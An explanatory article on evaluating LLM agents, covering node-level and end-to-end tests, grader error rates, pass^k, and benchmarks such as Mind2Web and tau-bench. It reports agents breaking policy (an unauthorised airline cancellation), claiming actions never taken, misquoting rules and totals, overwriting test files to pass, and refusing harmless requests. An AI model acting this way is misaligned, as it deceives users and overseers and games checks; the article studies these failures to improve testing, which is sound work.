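# Evaluating LLM agents on open-ended tasks: why tests pass and users still see failures

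## Agents, workflows and what it means to pass a test

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a database query or a web browser, reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and do office work, and they test them before release much as they would any other program. Each test run ends in a pass or a fail, but a pass does not necessarily mean that the agent did what somebody wanted.

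Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations. In one of them, a *simulated user* (a second language model playing the customer) asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's written policy forbids the cancellation, but the agent cancels anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A language model that judged the run from its record passed it. A program that compared the airline's database with the correct final database failed it. Live services usually have only the first kind of check, because nobody has written down the correct final database for each real customer, so a company that relies on it would count this run as a success.

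### The parts of an agent and the record of a run

An agent combines a language model with a *harness* (many papers write *scaffold*), the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and permissions. Anyone who tests an agent tests the two together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the harness matters a good deal. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in a general-purpose harness and in harnesses built for one benchmark (a shared set of test tasks). The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark that requires agents to reproduce the computations in research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs. A test result therefore applies to a specific model and harness used together, and may no longer hold if either changes.

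Products also differ in how much they leave to the model. In a *structured workflow*, developers break the task in advance into fixed steps with fixed routes between them. LangChain's *Graph API*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes such a workflow as a graph in which *nodes* do the work and edges determine what runs next. One node might classify a customer's message and another call the refund tool. An agent in the full sense instead defines its own process as it goes. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* draws the distinction in much the same terms.

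Every run leaves a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It also leaves the world in some end state, which may not match what the agent reported. If an agent says it has booked a flight but the airline's database has no reservation, the run is a *false success*. In a *corrupt success*, the database ends up right, but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer along the way. A *grader* is whatever marks the run as a pass or fail based on the trajectory, the end state or both.

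### Testing one step, the path or the whole run

A *node-level test* gives one node a prepared input and checks only that node's output. For example, it might check whether the classifier labels the message "my parcel never came" as a missing delivery. LangChain's *Application-specific evaluation approaches* lists three advantages: the test needs only a single model call, a simple program can compare the chosen tool with the expected one, and a failure identifies the step that needs work. Developers can easily write an input for the first node, but a realistic input for the tenth is much harder to invent because it must contain everything the earlier nodes did, including their mistakes.

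A system can also produce a wrong result when every node works, which is a separate problem from small error rates multiplying along a chain. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, describes systems in which each sub-agent correctly handles the task it receives, but that task is the wrong one or arrives at the wrong point in the sequence. Testing each sub-agent on its own would not reveal this failure.

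An *end-to-end test* runs the whole agent from the request to the final result. It comes closest to what a user experiences, and it covers the connections between steps. It is also slow, and a failure gives little hint of where things went wrong. Checking only the result can also miss many failures. *AgentEval* (2026) reports that, on three production workflows, scoring each step caught 2.17 times as many failures as scoring the end result. Those workflows were mostly linear, which probably suits step-by-step scoring best.

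A *trajectory test* checks which tools the agent called and in what order. It can catch an agent that issued the right refund without first confirming who was asking. But most tasks have more than one good path. Anthropic's engineers found tests that require an exact sequence of tool calls too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. They advise grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Looser trajectory tests require only that certain calls appear somewhere in the run. LangChain notes that these don't check what the agent passed to the tools, so an agent that refunds the wrong order would still get credit for calling the refund tool.

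### Programs, language models and people as graders

A program is the cheapest grader. It is fast and consistent, and its checks are explicit, but it checks only what someone thought to write into it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the benchmark of research computations, partly because the grading program expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After a researcher fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Programs can also pass agents that should fail. On a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had found the published answers online. A program that only compares answers does not distinguish these agents from ones that did the research. It also gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number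 while attempting the task.

An *LLM judge*, a language model used as a grader, can read free-form text and accept an answer in wording nobody anticipated. It costs more than a program, and developers have to check its verdicts against people's before relying on it, since a smooth conversation can mislead it. Even a judge that gives consistent verdicts needs this check. Im's judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it graded them twice, but agreed with the database comparison on 56.2%.

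People are the usual standard for calibrating the other two, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of them, but on whether it had complied with the policy in only 65%, even though both had the policy document in front of them. After a meeting to settle the criterion, agreement on compliance rose to 74%. The policy question still falls short of the standard in Anthropic's guide, which defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

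Most teams combine evaluation methods. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 74% relied on human checking, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rule-based checks. Combining methods helps only if each grader's findings can affect the verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, so the judge's notes could not stop a release. A generator produced these conversations, so the counts are weak evidence of how often real customers encounter such defects.

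### False positives and the inflated score

A *false positive* is a run that the grader passes although the agent did not do what was wanted. A *false negative* is a run that the grader fails although the agent did. The rejected "96.12" is a false negative. So, in Anthropic's telling, is a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and failed. (The airline might see that one differently.)

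Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, 60 good and 40 bad, and the grader passes all the good ones and 10 of the bad ones.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Bad runs | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The score is 70 when it should be 60. People often confuse two percentages that describe this error. The *false positive rate* is 25%, because 10 of the 40 bad runs passed. The share of passes that are wrong is 14%, or 10 of 70, and it depends on the agent as well as the grader. If the same grader scored an agent that was good in only 10 runs out of 100, it would pass about 22 of the 90 bad runs, and more than two-thirds of its passes would be wrong.

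Some papers divide by all runs instead, which would give 10% here. Im's "false pass" figure of 39.9% for the LLM judge is a share of all runs. Im's human labels imply that about 43% of all runs were bad, so the judge, a small model from 2025, passed roughly nine in ten of the bad runs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. Write θ for the true success rate, s for the share of good runs that the grader passes and f for the false positive rate. Then, on average,

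score = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

In the example this is 1 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. Solving for θ gives a correction:

θ = (score − f) / (s − f) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

A grader that also fails good runs can make the score too low. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the score is too high for any agent whose true rate is below 75% and too low for any agent above that. People have to label a sample of runs by hand to estimate s and f. In one of the paper's illustrations, about 200 labelled examples narrow the uncertainty range to under ten points.

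Now suppose the developers tune the agent against this grader and keep every change that raises the score. The agent still completes only 60 runs properly, but its bad runs look better, and 30 of the 40 now pass. The score rises to 90 with no benefit to users. Correcting the score with the old labels doesn't fix this, because it gives (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.87, when the true rate is still 0.60. The false positive rate has risen from 25% to 75%, and the developers can detect that only by labeling the new agent's runs.

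A similar drift happens even without deliberate tuning. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three fixed LLM judges assess code changes from 35 coding agents on 250 software issues. The judges accepted failed changes more often when they came from more capable agents, even when Li compared failures on the same issue. When Li corrected a new agent version's score with judge error rates measured on the old version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that is sampling noise, which the correction magnifies. Still, a team that calibrates its judge once and then ships several versions is relying on error rates that no longer apply to its agent.

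### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models vary from run to run, so one attempt per task shows little about reliability. Two measures deal with repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Here pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, while pass^k matters to a company whose agent serves the same kind of customer all day.

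Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard unbiased estimates, in which C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. Raising c/n to the power k instead overstates reliability on average.

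Evaluators should compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because an overall success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or 58%. The second agent is reliable on half the tasks, and its developers know which tasks to investigate.

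Extra attempts make the estimate for each task more precise, but they don't add tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for performance on tasks of that kind in general. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points. Common practice is even less rigorous. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

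Grader errors affect both measures, and they can badly inflate pass@k. If an agent can never do a task, but the grader passes each bad run with a probability of 25%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass in eight attempts is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%.

### What a test can fix in advance

Tests differ in how much they settle before the agent starts. Five things matter most.

| | A test that fixes it | A test that leaves it open |
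|---|---|---|
| Input | One prepared refund request | Whatever real customers type |
| Route | Classify, look up the order, refund | The agent chooses its own steps |
| End state | One correct database record | Any of many acceptable reports |
| Environment | A copy of the system, reset before each run | A live service that changes by itself |
| Standard of success | The refund equals the price paid | An expert's view of whether the work is good |

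A task becomes more *open-ended* as the test fixes fewer of these. If there is one correct end state, a program can grade the run by comparing records. Otherwise, an LLM judge or a person has to grade it, with the error rates and disagreements described above. For example, Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that the material it draws on keeps changing. If the environment is also open, evaluators may be unable to repeat a run under the same conditions. They then use *open-world evaluation*, giving an agent a long real-world task once or a few times and judging it mainly by reading what it did.

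The seven cases follow this order, from a refund workflow that fixes all five things to an agent that has to publish an iPhone app. In between, customer-service benchmarks let the agent choose its route but still require a correct final database, and replacing simulated customers with real people means the input is no longer fixed either. In coding, many different changes can repair the same bug, and tests may cover only part of what a project's maintainers want. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has to work in its users' own projects, and office work often has no single right answer. The order is rough because the five things don't all become less fixed at the same rate. The iPhone task has a clearer end state than most office work, since the app is either in the App Store or it isn't, but the agent has to get it there through a live service that no tester can reset.

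## A refund workflow tested node by node

Refunds follow written rules, so developers can break the work into steps and test each one. The shop in this section and its numbers are invented, but its tests resemble those developers write in practice. The shop handles refund requests with a structured workflow of six nodes, and its developers have written 200 tests for each node.

| Node | A prepared input | An output that passes |
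|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | "I'd like a refund for my kettle" | Refund |
| Find the order | The customer's account and the word "kettle" | Order 1041 |
| Check eligibility | Order 1041, delivered 12 days ago | Eligible |
| Compute the amount | Order 1041, one kettle at $40 | $40 |
| Issue the refund | Order 1041, $40 | One call to the refund tool with those values |
| Write the reply | $40 refunded on order 1041 | A message that gives the right amount |

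LangChain's *How to evaluate a graph* shows how to test a single node of a finished graph. The developer adds a small function that converts each example into the input the node expects, then runs the node alone on all the examples "to save time and costs". *Evaluations*, documentation from the workflow-automation software maker UiPath, separates node-level test sets from flow-level ones, which run the workflow end to end. Some of UiPath's checks, such as whether a tool received the right arguments, work only at node level.

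Suppose each of the shop's six nodes passes 196 of its 200 tests, or 98%. If live requests resemble the tests, errors at different nodes are independent, and any error makes the run fail, then about 89% of runs (0.98⁶) succeed. Two changes in live use lower that figure.

| Live use | Calculation | Good runs | Node tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resemble the tests | 0.98⁶ | 89% | 98% |
| The classifier is right on only 90% of live messages | 0.90 × 0.98⁵ | 81% | 98% |
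| In addition, 15% of customers want something no node covers | 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.98⁵ | 69% | 98% |

The last column stays the same because the tests have not changed. The 69% figure holds only if every uncovered request ends badly. A workflow that passes puzzling cases to a person would prevent some of those bad outcomes.

### How a run fails when every node passes

Prepared inputs are usually cleaner than real ones. A customer might write "2nd time asking, kettle lid cracked, also where are my mugs??" This is both a refund request and a delivery question, but the classifier has to return one label. The same is true of inputs to later nodes, which are often messier than the test cases. A developer testing the amount node will probably give it an order with one item and one price, while the order-finding node may pass it a correct record with two shipments, a voucher and a gift card. If the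 amount node gets 98% of tidy records right but only 80% of messy ones, and three in ten live records are messy, its live accuracy is about 93%, even though no earlier node has made a mistake.

When an earlier node makes a mistake, its output often still has a valid format. Suppose the customer bought two kettles this month, for $40 and $55, and the order-finding node picks the wrong one. It returns a real order number, so nothing crashes. The next four nodes correctly find that order eligible, compute its price, refund it and report the refund. All four do what their tests require, but the customer receives the wrong amount.

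The routes between nodes can also be wrong. In LangChain's example, a separate function decides which node runs next, and a test that runs one node alone leaves that function out. The shop might add a "damaged item" label to its classifier and update the classifier's tests, but not the routing function, which sends unfamiliar labels straight to the reply node. The customer with the cracked lid would then get a polite message but no refund. A fallback path to a human would limit the harm, but *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) found such safeguards relatively uncommon in 6,003 public workflows on n8n, an automation platform. The paper studied shared designs rather than live runs, and companies may well add safeguards before they use a template.

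In a conversation with several turns, the workflow can act on outdated information. A LangChain graph keeps a shared state that its nodes read and update, and developers choose for each field whether a new value replaces the old one or is added to it. Suppose the customer asks about the kettle and then writes "sorry, I meant the toaster". If the workflow keeps the old order number, it refunds the kettle. If it replaces the order number but keeps the earlier "eligible" result, it refunds the toaster without checking its eligibility. Node tests start from a fresh, consistent state, so neither mistake can occur in them.

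Other customers want things that nobody planned for. One has cancelled the bank card used for the order and wants the money sent elsewhere. Another received the kettle as a gift and wants to exchange it without the giver finding out. The classifier can only choose among its existing labels, and "refund" is probably the closest. More tests of the six nodes would not reveal this problem, because developers test each node on the job they built it to do. UiPath advises developers to include ambiguous and malformed inputs and to draw on real ones from production. That helps with messy wording, but only tests that follow a customer's message through the whole workflow will reveal a request that no node was built to handle.

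The expected outputs can be wrong too. UiPath lets developers capture a trial run and turn its inputs and outputs into a test, and ServiceNow's *Frequently asked questions about agentic evaluations* mentions building datasets from the logs of previous runs. Building tests this way is quick, but it treats past behaviour as correct. If the amount node has always refunded the delivery charge against the shop's policy, the captured tests pass only if it keeps doing so. The faulty node then scores 100%, and tests fail when a developer repairs it. Captured tests help detect changes, but regressions can still get past a company's tests and reach users, as the Claude Code case will show.

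### What 200 passes out of 200 prove

Suppose a node passes all 200 tests. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of 200 passes is (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when q is 1.49%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the node fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs like those tested. With a much smaller test set, this upper limit would be much higher.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
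|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 200 | Above 1.5% |

UiPath warns that "three passing data points is not confidence", and its own practical example has ten. ServiceNow recommends at least 100 scenarios.

If errors at the six nodes are independent, the 1.5% limit on each node's failure rate also applies to the whole workflow, rather than the 9% you get by adding the six limits. The chance that all 1,200 tests pass is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)²⁰⁰, where p₁ to p₆ are the nodes' true success rates. The product in parentheses is the workflow's success rate, so 200 passing tests per node limit the workflow's failure rate just as 200 passing tests limit a single node's. With that many tests, chance in the test results is a fairly small part of the problem.

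The larger problem is that the limit applies only to "inputs like those tested". Passing 200 tests on tidy messages doesn't limit the failure rate on pasted email threads or on the 15% of requests that no node covers. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same pool, but 200 rewordings of ten requests provide much closer to ten tests' worth of evidence than 200. If the expected outputs came from the system's own runs, 200 passes show only that the system still does what it did before.

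### When multiplying the scores misleads

Real errors tend to cluster. A rambling message, for example, is hard for the classifier, the order-finding node and the reply node alike. If the shop's six nodes all failed on the same 2% of requests, 98% of runs would go well. If no two nodes ever failed on the same request, 88% would. Multiplying the six success rates, which is valid only if errors are independent, gives 89%, close to the bottom of that range. People often use the same multiplication to argue that long chains of steps must fail, since 50 steps at 98% each would succeed only 36% of the time.

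Agents can also recover from errors. If a later step repairs half of them, each node spoils only 1% of runs, and 0.99⁶, or 94%, of runs succeed. Live conditions lower the success rate, as the 81% and 69% above show. Live performance can therefore be higher or lower than the product of the test scores.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measured both step accuracy and whole-task success for web agents. It collected 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, such as finding a flight or booking a table, and recorded people carrying them out. A model then had to predict each action from a saved copy of the page. It passed a step if it chose both the right element and the right operation, and it passed a task only if it got every step right. The setup is very close to a node test because the model received the correct history of earlier actions for each prediction, even if its own earlier predictions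 had been wrong.

The model with the best step accuracy got 52.0% of steps right but completed only 5.2% of tasks. Tasks averaged 7.3 actions, and 0.52^7.3 is about 0.8%, so the model completed roughly six times as many tasks as that calculation predicts. Differences in task length explain part of the gap, since a three-step task would succeed 14% of the time at the same step accuracy. Clustered errors probably explain some of the rest. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to differences in website design, which would concentrate errors on certain sites. Recovery from errors cannot explain the gap, because the grading did not allow for it.

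Step accuracy was also a poor guide to which model finished more tasks. A smaller version of the same model got fewer steps right, 50.3%, but completed more tasks, 7.1% compared with 5.2%. On websites absent from its training data, the larger model's step accuracy dropped to 38.9%, while its task success barely changed, at 5.1%. Each of these task figures rests on about ten to twenty successes, so the differences could be chance. The models are also long out of date. The grading counted any valid route as a failure if the human demonstrator had not taken it, so 5.2% probably understates what the larger model could have done.

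### From saved pages to live websites

Saved web pages go out of date. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade every run of six agents. OpenAI's Operator scored 61%, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56%, and the other four were all near 30%. Some agents' reported scores on WebVoyager, an older live-web benchmark, were close to 90%. But its tasks were easy enough that a simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample.

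Operator also regularly rechecked the task's requirements and corrected filters it had missed or set wrongly. Multiplying step scores would count a run with any of those errors as failed, even though Operator corrected them. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

Agents have since come close to solving Online-Mind2Web. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8%. Müller, chief executive of the company Browser Use, reports in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that it reached 97%. The graders have also changed, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the agents have improved. Müller argues that the benchmark's original LLM judge, which relies on screenshots, treats data that an agent fetched with code as made up. Browser Use built its own judge and aligned it with human verdicts. The benchmark's maintainers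 worry about the opposite error, in which the judge accepts claims that an agent did make up. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* tells entrants not to show the judge an agent's final answer, because such claims in it cause many false positives.

High scores on Online-Mind2Web did not carry over to tasks in which the agent has to change something. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday jobs on 144 live sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications, and blocked only the final request so that no real order went through. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models, completed 33.3%. The harness differed from OpenAI's, which may explain part of GPT-5.4's drop. But agents also ran into bot checks, refused harmless requests, or filled in a whole form and stopped before submitting it. Someone preparing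 inputs for a node test would probably not think to include a bot check between two pages.

Newer models do better on live work. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model in November on 77 tasks such as choosing products, planning trips and doing research. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with a pass rate of 54.55%, compared with 32.30% across all runs. To pass, a run had to score at least 85% overall without a serious weakness in any part, so an itinerary with good hotels but no transport could fail. Even the strongest agents often lost points for claims that the web pages they cited didn't fully support.

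*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an agent reaches the right page separately from whether it returns the right answer. It concludes that navigation success alone poorly predicts how useful an agent is. *WebFovea* (2026) lists scores on *WebRetriever*'s end-to-end tasks of 28% for an agent built on Kimi K3 and 9% for an older one built on GPT-4o.

Testers sometimes filter live inputs too. *Back to Basics* (2026) excludes outdated tasks and tasks that no agent could complete from the testers' network. Removing 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. Dropping nine blocked websites from Online-Mind2Web made almost no difference (26.1% against 25.7%). These exclusions make sense for comparing agents, but when a shop blocks the agent, the customer's request still fails.

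### Where tool-using agents go wrong

A refund workflow resembles business software more than the open web. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in that setting, with 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In one comparison, three combinations of model and harness were given the same 100 cases in two forms. When the agents received all the evidence and a proposed action, and only had to judge whether the action was allowed, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence, construct the action and carry it out, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of cases.

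All 100 proposed actions were allowed, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100% on the judging task. Lin and colleagues checked for this with 24 invalid actions per combination, and the agents rejected every one. They also ran a more balanced comparison, in which allow, block and postpone were each the right answer equally often, and the agents received a proposed action in both forms. The gaps were then much smaller, mostly between 5 and 13 points, and one combination did better when it had to look up the evidence itself. Much of the original gap therefore seems to arise because an agent with a prepared input doesn't have to collect the relevant facts and put the action together.

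Their results on the timing of errors support this reading. In tasks that called for a single action, between 37% and 67% of the runs in which an agent acted involved acting before the necessary checks were finished. When the agent completed the checks first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. A node test of "issue the refund" would therefore produce excellent results, because it starts after most of the errors occur. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, three agents still acted in about half of the runs.

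Under this strict scoring, an agent fails if it makes a permitted refund without first establishing that the refund is permitted, even though the database ends up correct. (The next section covers these corrupt successes.) The agents also chose their own steps, whereas the shop's workflow always runs the eligibility check before the refund. That fixed order should prevent many premature refunds, which is a good reason to use a structured workflow for this kind of task. But the order does not help if the eligibility node has checked the wrong kettle. Similarly, Lin and colleagues point out that reading the amount of one charge on an account does not establish the amount of another, even if the two match.

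### What node tests are good for

Node tests are cheap because each usually needs only one model call, so the shop can run all 1,200 after every change to a prompt. Testing an agent on whole tasks costs more. Kapoor and colleagues spent between $171 and $1,610 to run each of the ten most accurate agents on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, or roughly $0.57 to $5.37 per task. On ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per task in model time. Human grading adds to the cost, and Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers it for Online-Mind2Web at $3,500 for the full set, or about $12 per task.

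Node tests are also repeatable. Huang and colleagues saved a set of finished agent outputs and graded them again 30 days later against the live web. The average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. A saved input to the amount node doesn't change, so a drop in the score must come from either the node or the model's randomness. When a customer complains about a wrong refund, the error could be in any of the six nodes.

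Node tests can also cover rare events. The shop's developers can give the refund node a payment service that times out, or an order in a discontinued currency, without waiting for a customer to run into either. UiPath's *Why evaluations matter for AI agents* recommends starting with synthetic data and mock tools because running every test with live data and real tool calls gets expensive.

Developers can keep some of these advantages while using realistic inputs. LangChain's *Evaluate on intermediate steps* describes checks that grade individual steps in the record of a complete run. The amount node then works on whatever the order-finding node actually produced, including vouchers, and developers can still trace a failure to a particular step. However, each test requires a full run, and somebody still chooses the request that starts it.

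The shop has to look at real requests to find the 15% of customers whom no node serves. Someone could pick 100 past conversations at random and read each from the first message to the refund record. If the true success rate is 69%, the reader would probably count between 60 and 78 successes, few enough to rule out the 89% estimated from the node tests.

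## Customer service agents graded by the final database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) mostly ignores the path an agent takes, because requiring an exact path would fail many good customer-service conversations. It compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the one database state that a correct conversation should produce.

### How τ-bench works

The benchmark simulates two companies, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools that read and change it, and a written policy. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The tools enforce some rules but leave others to the agent. For example, the airline's cancellation tool doesn't check whether the customer is entitled to cancel.

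The simulated customer receives a hidden script with an identity, a goal and some preferences, and it improvises the wording. When it ends the conversation, the grader makes two checks. The final database must be identical to the expected one, and the agent's messages must contain certain strings if the task lists any. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The expected database contains only the return, and the agent's replies must include "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies them:

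score = (database matches) × (required strings present)

Grading by the final database works only if the script allows a single correct outcome. If the script left out the payment method, the simulated customer might pick a different card in each run, and an agent that made no mistakes would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a script, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity and repeated the process. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and looked closely at those that agents rarely or never solved. They ended up with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Running one shop task cost about $0.61 in model use, with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer, and no person had to read the conversation to grade it.

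### A keyboard and a thermostat

In the script for another task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. He will accept a keyboard without a backlight if necessary, and he wants to settle everything in one go.

GPT-4o asks for an email address. The customer prefers not to give one and offers a name and postcode, which the policy also accepts. The agent finds the order and looks up the keyboards. The preferred model is out of stock, so the customer chooses one without a backlight for $269.16. The agent repeats the details, gets a yes and submits the exchange, with a refund of $3.17. Then the customer brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the right model and gets another yes, but the tool returns an error because it accepts only delivered orders, and the first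 exchange has changed the order's status to "exchange requested". The agent passes the customer to a human.

Under the policy, the agent can use the exchange tool only once per order and must collect all the items first. The expected database contains both exchanges and the actual one contains only the keyboard exchange, so the run fails. A node-level test of the keyboard exchange would probably have passed, because the agent had the right customer, item, price and confirmation. The agent's mistake was submitting the exchange before asking what else the customer wanted to change.

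Other mistakes don't show up in the final database. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without asking for confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still pass. They also removed the policy document to measure how much the scores depend on it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks. Common sense seems to be enough for most of the shop tasks, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent follows written rules.

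### A customer who also has tools

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shop and the airline and adds a telecom company, where the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's line, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the simulated phone. A program assembles each telecom task from small faults, each with one function that creates it, one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. The program also confirms that the task remains unsolved until every repair is made. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

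The telecom grader checks particular facts about the final state, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases. It therefore accepts any sequence of actions that gets the phone working, but it is less strict about everything else. An agent that repaired the connection and also made an unwanted change to the account could pass if none of the listed facts covered that change.

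Giving the simulated customer a phone to operate also made it more reliable. Barres and colleagues found simulator errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% of shop conversations, and critical errors in 6%, compared with 12%.

### What an agent scores for doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that does nothing. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with the 35% of airline tasks that GPT-4o had passed.

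The silent agent passes tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. These tasks list no required strings, so the grader passes both silence and a proper refusal. A second trivial agent, which outputs all the data it can find, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. It gained a few extra passes where the required string was as short as "4". Repeating the runs doesn't reveal the problem, because the silent agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%.

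An agent that refuses for the right reason deserves to pass, so the audit doesn't mean that every airline score is 38 points too high. Agents also don't refuse automatically. Without the policy, GPT-4o scored 11% on the airline tasks, far below the silent agent, so it presumably made forbidden changes in most of the tasks where it should have refused. But the audit does show that an overall score can overstate how well an agent handles tasks that require a change. An agent that scores 60% might be handling every refusal correctly and only about a third of the tasks that require a change, since (60 − 38) / 62 is 35%. Publishing separate scores for the two groups would show how well an agent does on each.

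Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. The first part covers whether solving a task requires the ability it is meant to test, the second whether passing the grader means that the agent solved the task, and the third what the benchmark's makers disclose. Seven benchmarks had problems with the first part, seven with the second and all ten with the third. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. But in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken the graders for 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

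Running an agent that does nothing is among the easiest checks on the list, but only one of the ten benchmarks had published a score for any trivial baseline.

### The right database after the wrong conduct

Corrupt successes look like ordinary good service, so they are harder to find than a silent agent, which is easy to spot once somebody tries it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, looked for corrupt successes among τ-bench passes. They made four consistency checks on the record of each run.

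| Check | What it compares | A violation they found |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | Offering compensation to a customer who did not qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the rules and the actual rules | Describing a 48-hour free cancellation window when the policy allows 24 hours |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and its tool calls | Agreeing to a transfer and never making it |
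| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent gives and the tool results | Quoting a total of $282 when the records implied $542 |

Two further checks measure whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. A run counts as a clean success only if it passes τ-bench's own grader and all six checks. GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

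| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Clean success rate | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
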